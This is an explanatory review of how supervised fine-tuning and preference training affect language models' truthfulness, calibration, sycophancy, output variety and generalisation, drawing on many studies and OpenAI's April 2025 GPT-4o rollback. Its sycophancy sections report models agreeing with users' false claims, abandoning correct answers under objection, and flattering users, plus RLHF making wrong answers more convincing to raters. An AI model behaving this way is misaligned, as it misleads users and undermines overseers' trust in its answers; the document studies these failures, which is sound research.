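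Many recent developers, including the DeepSeek and Kimi teams, do only light SFT before reinforcement learning. Ai2 instead used 2.3 million traces in SFT for Olmo 3 and still reported gains from reinforcement learning. The two approaches needn't conflict, because training on millions of different solutions doesn't push a model toward one fixed answer the way 32 passes over the same solutions can.

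## How does each affect truthfulness, confidence and deference to the user?

Both methods can make a model less truthful, for different reasons. SFT trains a model to state the target text as fact, even when nothing the model learned earlier supports it. Preference training rewards answers that raters like, which are sometimes wrong. But measurements at successive training stages show that models can start giving in to users before they have seen any preference labels, so preference training isn't the only cause of deference.

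### Learning to guess

Suppose an SFT dataset contains the question "Where is Benedict located?" with the ground-truth answer "Hubbard County". The base model has not learned this fact, and its own answers include Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. Training can lower the loss by storing the fact. It can also make the model more likely to name a specific place when it has no basis for one, and this tendency carries over to other questions.

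The risk depends on the task. An entailment answer follows from the sentences in the prompt, so the model needs no outside facts. FLAN's collection also includes questions about world knowledge, which do need them. Demonstrations carry the same risk if the person or model writing them has knowledge that the trained model lacks.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model. They made short questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 170 answers to each from the base model. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, which was the case for 36% of questions. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to rely on what it had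 learned in pretraining.

The model was slow to learn the unknown facts. Its accuracy on a development set peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model reproduced every training answer, and the harm was large. A simple formula fitted the test accuracy across the runs well:

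accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the dataset. Learning a dataset made up entirely of known facts would give an accuracy of 44.2%, and learning one made up entirely of unknown facts would give 28.6%. For kinds of question absent from training, the coefficients were closer to zero (3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs. Memorizing where unfamiliar places are can therefore make a model worse at, for example, naming the founders of organizations.

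The next table gives test accuracy in percent for models trained on one kind of fact. The last two columns cover only facts that the base model always got right when it chose its most likely answer.

| Facts in training | All questions, best point | All questions, 50 passes | Well-known facts, best point | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right before training | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
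| Sometimes right | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

After 50 training passes over facts it didn't know, the model gave wrong answers for 44% of the facts it had known well. The most useful facts to train on were those it had got right only some of the time.

SFT can also teach a model to say "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues used a dataset in which half the questions were ones the model couldn't answer before fine-tuning. When they replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know", the fine-tuned model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. Without the replacement, it answered every question and got 43% right. The replacement therefore cut wrong answers from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but it also cut right answers from 43% to 36%. A public dataset can't provide the right labels for every model, because it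 gives one answer per question and base models differ in which questions they can already answer.

The experiment covers one model and one-line answers, and its 50 passes over the data are far more than the two in Tülu 3's SFT. Other work supports the same conclusion. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which a model that had learned names as new answers became more likely to produce them even in irrelevant contexts. In another study, models answered unfamiliar questions the way unfamiliar examples were answered in their fine-tuning data, which would explain why "I don't know" works as a training target. To address this problem, Meta matched Llama 3's instruction data to what the model had learned in pretraining.

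### When raters can't catch the mistake

A preference comparison can penalize guessing if the rater notices wrong answers. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, "I don't know" gets 0 and a wrong answer gets −1, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of 2p − 1. Guessing is then better than saying "I don't know" only when p is above 50%. If the rater can't tell right from wrong and gives every confident answer a 1, guessing always gets a higher reward than "I don't know".

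InstructGPT's mixed results fit this. On tasks where the completion should use only information in the prompt, such as summarising a text, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 21% of its completions, against 41% of GPT-3's. In OpenAI's announcement, which combined several model sizes, SFT on demonstrations lowered the rate from GPT-3's 41% to 8%, and RLHF then raised it to 17%. The same announcement reported results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Answers were truthful and informative 22% of the time for GPT-3, 21% after SFT and 41% after RLHF, so the entire gain came from the preference stage.

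InstructGPT also hedged too much. It sometimes responded to a simple question by saying that there was no single answer and listing several. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Yet the model could also accept a false premise without comment. For example, it gave reasons when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

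Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured how often people and reward models prefer a well-written wrong answer to a correct one. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred a persuasive response that agreed with the user to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that explained the mistake to the persuasive response, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the persuasive response 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The team had used a reward model to pick each wrong response from 4,096 attempts, which made these responses unusually persuasive, so the rates don't describe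 ordinary chatbot errors.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF itself makes errors more convincing. They gave people a few minutes to judge answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems, from models before and after RLHF. People approved more of the answers after RLHF, although the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs.

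### Confidence before and after training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. Its confidence can mean the probability it assigns to an answer or the number it writes when asked how sure it is, and training can change these in opposite directions.

In theory, SFT should favour calibrated probabilities, since its loss is lowest when they match the frequencies in the data. Reward training lacks this property. Suppose a model gives two answers accurate probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the more likely answer by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.92 even though it is still right only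 60% of the time.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy less closely after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, its expected calibration error rose from 0.7% to 7.4%. To compute this error, researchers group answers by confidence, then average the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

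*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three newer base models with their released instruction-tuned versions. These are the models' MMLU results in percent.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error, probabilities | Calibration error, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Base | 71.8 | 59.8 | 4.4 | 40.8 |
| | Instruct | 71.7 | 68.7 | 21.3 | 29.8 |
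| Mistral 7B | Base | 59.6 | 84.9 | 1.2 | 36.6 |
| | Instruct | 59.7 | 91.5 | 22.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 64.1 | 48.2 | 0.5 | 16.6 |
| | Instruct | 68.4 | 91.8 | 5.9 | 23.7 |

Across these models and three benchmarks, the calibration error of the probabilities rose in all nine cases, while the error of stated confidence fell in six. However, Llama 3.1 Instruct's stated confidence barely changed with its accuracy. It averaged 90% to 92% on every benchmark, while accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Its stated confidence was well calibrated on the easiest benchmark mainly because the model was usually right there.

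The released models had been through several kinds of training, so this comparison can't separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) come closest to a stage-by-stage measurement in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They measured firmness, the gap in log-probability between a model's chosen answer and its second choice. Post-training multiplied this gap by about two to twenty, depending on the model and dataset. In Tülu 3, the gap grew during SFT and DPO, then stayed the same through RLVR. In OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, it grew at every stage.

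A model that is always right should be very firm, so firmness alone doesn't show poor calibration. But accuracy rose much less than firmness did, and the released models typically gave their chosen MMLU answer a probability between 0.89 and 1.0, well above their accuracy. SFT therefore seems to contribute to overconfidence as well, even though its loss would ideally produce good calibration. Making the base model larger had little effect on firmness. In a plain-text format, the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was less firm than the 8-billion-parameter Instruct version.

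### The case against approval

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people like to hear they are right, so raters prefer responses that agree with the user, the reward model learns this preference, and training turns it into behavior. Sharma and colleagues looked for this preference among raters in 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 described each pair using 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model then predicted the human choice from them. With the other features held equal, matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, and no feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

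Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when such a preference becomes behavior. Consider a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let p₁ be the share of the starting model's completions that agree with the user and p₀ the share that don't. At the RLHF optimum, the share that agree changes by

p₁p₀(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(r/β) over the two groups of completions, and Z is its average over all of them. Suppose every agreeing completion scores 0.2 higher than every correction, and β is 0.1. A model that agreed 30% of the time would then agree 76% of the time. A model that agreed 1% of the time would reach only 7%, so a starting model that rarely gives in offers some protection even against a biased reward.

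Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward favours agreement overall only if the log-odds of raters choosing an agreeing response over a correcting one are positive on average across pairs. A simple majority of raters favouring agreement isn't enough. If raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs and the correction 99% of the time in a tenth, the average is slightly negative, and the reward favours correction overall.

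To test public reward models, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of a set of questions in which the user was mistaken. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Although the reward models scored correcting responses higher on most prompts, a model trained with PPO was still more sycophantic overall than the SFT model it was compared with.

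The preference for agreement in the human data is also weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three public datasets agreed with the user. Chatbot Arena's labels are votes by the site's users, while Community Alignment recruited annotators in five countries to capture different values. The gap is the first percentage minus the third.

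| Dataset | Preferred response agrees more | Equal | Agrees less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 | +1.5 |

Many of the positive gaps come from cases where the user was right and agreeing was the better answer. When the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap ranged from +23.4 in Chatbot Arena to +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, as Arena users do. The Arena figure is consistent with this, but the datasets also differ in many other ways.

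Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning against an AI judge whose instructions emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with those values played down. The effect is modest, given that the team chose the values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy.

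### Sycophancy without approval labels

Flan-PaLM became more sycophantic than its base model, PaLM, even though it was fine-tuned on task datasets with recorded answers rather than on people's approval of its responses. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) compared the two models on questions about politics, philosophy and language research that have no correct answer. Each prompt began with a user's description of themselves and their views. Fine-tuning increased agreement with the user at every model size, by an average of 26% at 8 billion parameters. Agreement also rose with size in the base model, by about 20% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters.

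Flan-PaLM models also deferred to users on matters of fact. All but the smallest rejected absurd sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 nearly every time, but the models tended to agree when the user claimed to be a mathematics professor who believed the sum. Wei, Huang and colleagues suggest that nothing in the training data distinguished opinions from instructions, so a model trained to do what the prompt says may treat the user's view as part of the request.

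Their remedy was more multitask fine-tuning. They turned records from 17 classification datasets into true or false claims, added a user who agreed or disagreed at random, and set the target answer by the dataset's label alone. After 1,000 training steps, the models repeated users' opinions 5% to 10% less often. The larger models rejected almost all the wrong sums whatever the user said, but the smallest began to agree with every one. They also had to remove claims that the model couldn't judge without the user's opinion. The targets for those claims are effectively random for the model, so training on them teaches it to guess, much as training on unknown facts does.

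Fine-tuning on ground-truth answers can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on whether the prompts include users who are wrong. This result may not extend to all models, because ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed little sycophancy in the team's early tests.

### Thirteen checkpoints

Yao and colleagues tested 13 saved versions of open models to find where sycophancy originates. The models came from five families and had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The tests used four sets of multiple-choice questions, including 20 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. The table below gives accuracy in percent without any suggestion from a user. The question set in the last column comes from Sharma and colleagues.

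| Checkpoint | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | Sharma set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | 56 | 68 | 38 | 63 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | 56 | 77 | 45 | 69 |
| OLMo 2 DPO | 58 | 77 | 47 | 69 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 57 | 76 | 45 | 68 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 64 | 77 | 41 | 69 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 67 | 83 | 58 | 76 |
| Tülu 3 SFT | 63 | 78 | 50 | 73 |
| Tülu 3 DPO | 63 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| Tülu 3 final | 64 | 78 | 48 | 73 |
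| Qwen2.5 base | 71 | 89 | 62 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 71 | 89 | 68 | 77 |
| Mistral base | 58 | 73 | 39 | 74 |
| Mistral Instruct | 58 | 78 | 54 | 76 |

In the first test, a sentence before the question named one of the options, for instance "I think the answer is B". Most studies count how often this changes the answer, but that count depends both on how strongly the suggestion influences the model and on how much the model favoured its own answer beforehand. Suppose one model gives its own answer a probability of 0.9 and the suggested one 0.05, while a second gives them 0.5 and 0.2. Their own answers lead by 2.9 and 0.9 in log-probability. A suggestion that reduces each lead by 2 changes the second model's answer but not the first's, although it influenced both equally. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the reduction in the lead, which they call the push, and compared models on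 questions where their leads were similar.

Such suggestions already swayed every base model, and some sources swayed it more than others. A professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and an insistent user had more effect than an unsure one. The team compared ten such rankings between each base model and its released descendants on all four datasets, and the direction was the same in 196 of the 200 comparisons. Part of the effect has nothing to do with belief, since merely mentioning that B is one of the options had at least half the effect of a professor endorsing it.

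Post-training changed the size of these effects more than their order. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, a claim from the professor or the user raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by two to four units more than a bare mention did, compared with about one unit more in the base models. The Llama family, including Tülu 3, stayed close to its base models. Released models still changed their answers less often than base models in this test, because they favored their original answers more strongly. This would also make them less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user was right.

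The second test gave different results. The user objected after the model had answered, either with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right" or by naming another option. The table covers MMLU questions that the models had first answered correctly.

| User's reply | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Bare objection, least firm fifth of answers | 20% or less given up, except by Qwen2.5 | Over 50% in released models, nearly 100% in Llama 3.1 Instruct |
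| Bare objection, firmest fifth | Almost none given up | 6% to 52% in released models |
| "I think the answer is X" | Mistral keeps its firm answers; Llama 3.1 switches about half the time at every level | 61% to 100% switch to X |

On answers held equally firmly, every post-trained model gave in more often than its base model to an objection that named no alternative. Objections that named an alternative had a stronger effect, and OLMo 2 then gave up all of its firmest correct answers at every stage of post-training. A model weighing evidence would switch less often on answers it held firmly. Qwen2.5 Instruct did this, switching on about a quarter of its firmest answers and nearly all of its least firm ones. Yao and colleagues call the behavior of most of the others compliance.

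These tests score only the letter a model gives as its answer, and the conversations end after the second reply. Models that reason at length before answering may behave differently. The base models were less consistent on the two-option questions in the Sharma set.

### SFT and DPO separately

The Tülu 3 checkpoints show that SFT alone can make a model give in. Its base, Llama 3.1, mostly kept its answers after a bare objection. After SFT, with no preference labels yet, the model gave up more answers than at any later stage, whatever its firmness. DPO then reduced the problem. In OLMo 2 the rate rose from SFT to DPO and again in the final model. (OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn, so the effect of its SFT is unknown.)

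*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* traces sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to the DPO stage. DPO's loss function doesn't seem to be uniquely responsible, because six other methods that train on preferred and rejected answers produced at least as much sycophancy. Obviously sycophantic examples didn't explain it either, since removing up to 60,000 suspect training examples had little effect. The paper's explanation is that the behavior passed from a teacher model through answers unrelated to agreement. If so, preference training can spread sycophancy even when no rater rewards it.

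DPO thus reduced giving in for one Ai2 model and increased it for two others, which makes the data a likelier cause than the objective. The SFT results don't show that multitask fine-tuning causes giving in, either. Tülu 3's SFT mixture was mostly model-written responses and conversations, with only a small share from FLAN, and T0's records, unlike real conversations, have no second turn in which a user could object. If users in the training data are usually right when they complain, and the assistant usually apologizes, a model could learn to apologize even when the user is wrong, but no one has tested this on these checkpoints.

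### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI wrote that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

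Those ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect the bias to be strongest in that situation. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations could make the problem worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later measured a related effect in 14 models. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

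The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it followed the users' ratings. The update combined several changes, so we can't tell from OpenAI's account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up reward alone.

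## How does each affect variety and performance on new tasks?

Preference training usually makes a model's answers to the same prompt more alike, but SFT can have the same effect if its target texts come from only a few sources. On new tasks, models trained by reinforcement learning have often done better than models trained by SFT. In several experiments, that advantage disappeared once the SFT data was varied enough.

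### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Variety within a prompt is how much a model's answers differ when someone repeats the same request, such as asking many times for a story about a bear at the beach. Variety across prompts is how much its answers to different requests differ. A model that always wrote the same story about the bear and the same, quite different story about trains would have a lot of variety across prompts but none within them.

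Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured both kinds after SFT and after RLHF. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the human summaries and comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project. To measure variety within a prompt, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. To measure it across prompts, they took one summary of each post. They scored each set of summaries in three ways:

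- Wording: how many different sequences of one to five words the set contains, corrected for length.
- Meaning: one minus the average similarity of the texts, after another network has turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
- Logic: whether sentences from different summaries contradict each other, which raises the score, or entail each other, which lowers it.

The main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The team also published exact scores for OPT, an older family of models from Meta. These results are for the largest OPT model they trained, which has 6.7 billion parameters.

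| Measure | Within a prompt, SFT | Within a prompt, RLHF | Across prompts, SFT | Across prompts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, this model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. The smallest OPT model also lost variety across prompts, and its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.73 to 0.63. LLaMA lost a lot of variety within prompts and a little across them, though its logic scores hardly changed. Choosing the best of 16 SFT summaries with the reward model didn't reduce LLaMA's variety of wording or meaning across prompts, so the reward model's preferences alone can't explain the loss across prompts.

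Kirk and colleagues found that larger KL penalties reduced variety among responses to the same prompt and generally made the summaries worse too. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that a larger penalty should preserve variety by holding the model closer to the SFT model.

Low variety may not matter much in a summary. Early experiments on models that follow general instructions showed no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF, but the team suspects that its measures don't work well on long answers.

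### Where a newer model loses variety

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* tracks the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages, sampling 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks. The table shows how much each stage changed the variety of meaning among outputs for the same prompt, in percentage points, with the base model's variety set at 100%. RL-Zero skipped SFT and DPO.

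| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think lost most of its variety during SFT, before training on any preference pairs. All its reasoning traces came from two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and then trained on answers from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. DPO then removed much of what Instruct had regained. The number of sources could plausibly explain the difference, but the two SFT datasets also differ in other ways, such as whether they include reasoning.

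On creative writing prompts, Think's stories were similar in meaning but varied in wording. Its score for variety of wording rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An AI judge still preferred its stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety but won only about half of its comparisons. Think is therefore the better choice for getting one good story, but may not be for getting twenty different ideas.

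Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so the study also measured variety among correct answers only. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, 83% of the drop remained, so most of it came from correct answers becoming less varied. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, only 38% remained. The study also cites Shypula and colleagues (2025), who found that preference-tuned models had more variety than others among high-quality outputs.

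### A taste for typical text

Preference training narrows a model's output partly by design, because the RLHF optimum shifts probability toward the completions with the highest rewards. Raters may also prefer familiar text, which would narrow the output even among equally good completions. *Verbalized Sampling* reports this bias in preference datasets and argues that it is a central cause of the loss of variety. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators tend to favor responses to which a base model assigns higher probability, even among those matched for correctness.

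The formula for the RLHF optimum shows how such a bias would act. Suppose the reward is r(y) for quality plus a bonus of α log p_SFT(y | x) for being typical. The optimum is then proportional to

p_SFT(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting model writes three equally good stories with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Without the bonus, training wouldn't change these probabilities. If α equals β, training squares and rescales them, giving about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If α is five times β, the first story's probability rises to about 0.95. Collecting more labels wouldn't help, because a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would reproduce their bias.

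Other evidence suggests that the training texts themselves can reduce variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The same paper cites work by Liu that traces the loss of variety in another pipeline to the DPO stage. After alignment, all answers to the same question had the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions.

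*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares models' outputs with a target set of texts and finds that some models vary more than the target, depending on the model and the dataset, so the variety of outputs doesn't always narrow.

A model may also still represent alternatives it no longer writes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models standing in for survey respondents can describe how answers should be distributed, but their repeated answers don't follow that distribution. *Verbalized Sampling* uses this ability by asking a model to state a distribution over answers, which requires no further training.

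### A collapse blamed on the wrong method

Researchers call a severe loss of variety "mode collapse". The term became popular for language models in 2022, when a blogger known as janus described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave nearly the same answer to open questions. Janus blamed RLHF, an understandable assumption since OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had described RLHF at length.

The best-known example of collapse attributed to RLHF is text-davinci-002, but OpenAI's documentation lists it among the models trained by SFT. The training targets were human-written demonstrations and model outputs that labelers had rated 7 out of 7. This procedure uses no reward model or reinforcement learning, so it is not RLHF.

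The correction rules out the RLHF objective as the cause of the model's reduced variety, but not the labelers' ratings. Those ratings determined which outputs the model copied, so a preference for typical text could have narrowed the training data before SFT began. Kirk and colleagues later tested janus's hypothesis on models that had actually been trained with RLHF, and the small loss of variety across prompts in their LLaMA model supports it.

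### The claim that SFT memorises

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, compared the two kinds of training on two tasks whose rules they could change. In the first, GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four playing cards into an arithmetic expression that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In the second, V-IRL, the model must follow directions through real city streets. It trained with compass directions, such as "northeast", and the test required relative ones, such as "slightly left".

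The team used an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts text and images. They first used some SFT to stabilise the format of its answers, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a program checked each answer and the model could revise it. The table shows the percentage of card games solved or navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

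| Task | Before | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The result is less symmetrical than the title suggests. Reinforcement learning generalised only modestly in the card game, where it improved performance by 3 to 3.5 points and left about 85% of games unsolved. SFT's harm was much more striking, with navigation performance falling from 80.8% to 1.3%. That fall is too steep to blame on poor spatial reasoning, and suggests that the model had stopped following the instruction about which words to use.

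### Varying the instructions

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested that explanation on the same card game and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The models learned to move with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4, success fell to zero. The researchers then gave the models the new instructions but kept scoring by the old words, and a Qwen model solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play, but it ignored the instructions, which had never varied in training.

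To fix this, the team replaced the four words with random ones in every training example and stated their meanings in the prompt. They also tried training targets that included worked reasoning. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in percent, averaged over three ways of renaming the moves and three kinds of harder puzzle. The last column gives results for the card game with the rule that Chu and colleagues used as their test.

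| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed moves | Harder puzzles | Cards worth 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 | 0 | 39 | 6 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 | 88 | 32 | 7 |
| SFT on worked reasoning | 100 | 58 | 46 | 86 |
| SFT on worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 98 | 57 | 89 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 67 | 27 | 80 |

Varied prompts fixed the failures on renamed moves but not on harder puzzles. On the original test rule, they raised success only from 6% to 7%, so Lin and colleagues overstate the result when they write that prompt diversity resolves the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Varied prompts did work when the face cards took unfamiliar values below 10, such as 5 or 7, but the model needed worked reasoning for values above 10, which it had never had to calculate with.

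The claim that SFT matches reinforcement learning also needs qualifying, because the worked reasoning used for SFT itself depended on reinforcement learning. The team first trained a different Qwen model on each task by reinforcement learning, then kept only its correct solutions. The direct comparison was also weak in places, since a Llama model reached only 43% on the original Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning, compared with 92% after SFT on answers.

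T0's developers had used much the same remedy in 2021, varying the answer words between templates. Extra prompts for each dataset helped T0 but made almost no difference to FLAN, and the Sokoban result suggests a reason. A model trained on one task with a single template can learn to do the task without using the template. When a model is trained on dozens of tasks, the instructions differ between datasets even with one template each, so it learns less from additional templates.

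### Covering more ways to solve a problem

Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning often give SFT far less data. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning typically generates eight solutions to each problem, while SFT uses one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and tested it on 12 other kinds of reasoning task. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on about 15,000 correct solutions, one per problem, improved its mathematics as much but did worse than reinforcement learning on the other tasks.

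The gap between SFT and reinforcement learning closed as the SFT dataset grew. With 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT did almost as well on the other tasks. Adding 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers, to match the total number reinforcement learning had produced, made SFT perform equally well. SFT on the best mixture, with 90% of solutions from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger Qwen model, did better than reinforcement learning.

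To find out what the extra data contributed, Hou and colleagues had a language model label the method behind each solution. It identified 138 methods, a few common and many rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used the rare methods more often and solved more test questions with them. SFT apparently generalises by using methods that its data covers well, and data with a single solution per problem leaves out many methods.

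Answer format probably also explains some of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the model after reinforcement learning 45.7%, and one SFT model 1.1%. Guessing would give about 10%, so the 1.1% most likely means the scoring software couldn't find an answer in the expected form. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about 3 of the 10 points that reinforcement learning added to the average.

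### How far this applies to preferences and task collections

In these three studies, the rewards come from programs that check answers, not from human preferences, and each study's SFT data covers a single game, navigation task or subject instead of a multitask collection. So they don't show that RLHF generalises better than training on T0's data.

The lesson about data still applies, because a model can ignore any part of a prompt that never changes, whether it is trained to output a Sokoban move or an entailment label. SFT doesn't by itself prevent generalisation. FLAN and T0 both improved on held-out tasks through SFT alone, and Chu and colleagues themselves cite FLAN as an example.

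The advantage of reinforcement learning carries over less reliably. A program that checks arithmetic is just as accurate on new sums, but a reward model can misjudge unfamiliar text. In summarisation experiments by Kirk and colleagues, the reward model lost little accuracy on unfamiliar text. It matched human choices 75.8% of the time on Reddit posts and 71.6% of the time on news articles, which were not in its training data.

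The summaries themselves are weaker evidence. GPT-4 judged that RLHF beat SFT on both Reddit posts and news, but quality fell about equally for both methods from Reddit to news. On a sample of 25 news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF model's summary to the human-written reference 24% of the time and the SFT model's 8% of the time. Human judges preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. The sample is tiny, but the human judgments leave open whether people would see any advantage for RLHF on news.

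On AlpacaEval, whose requests differ moderately from the training data, SFT and RLHF models trained to follow general instructions kept their quality about equally well. The RLHF models did much better at keeping their quality on requests with several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance. This is the best evidence here that preference training helps with unfamiliar requests, but it isn't conclusive. RLHF models tend to write longer answers, and GPT-4, which was again the judge, may have favoured them for their length.

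### Forgetting

Training for a new task can make a model worse at things it could already do. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less of this forgetting than SFT, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task. In their experiments, forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured as KL divergence on the new task, rather than on the training algorithm.

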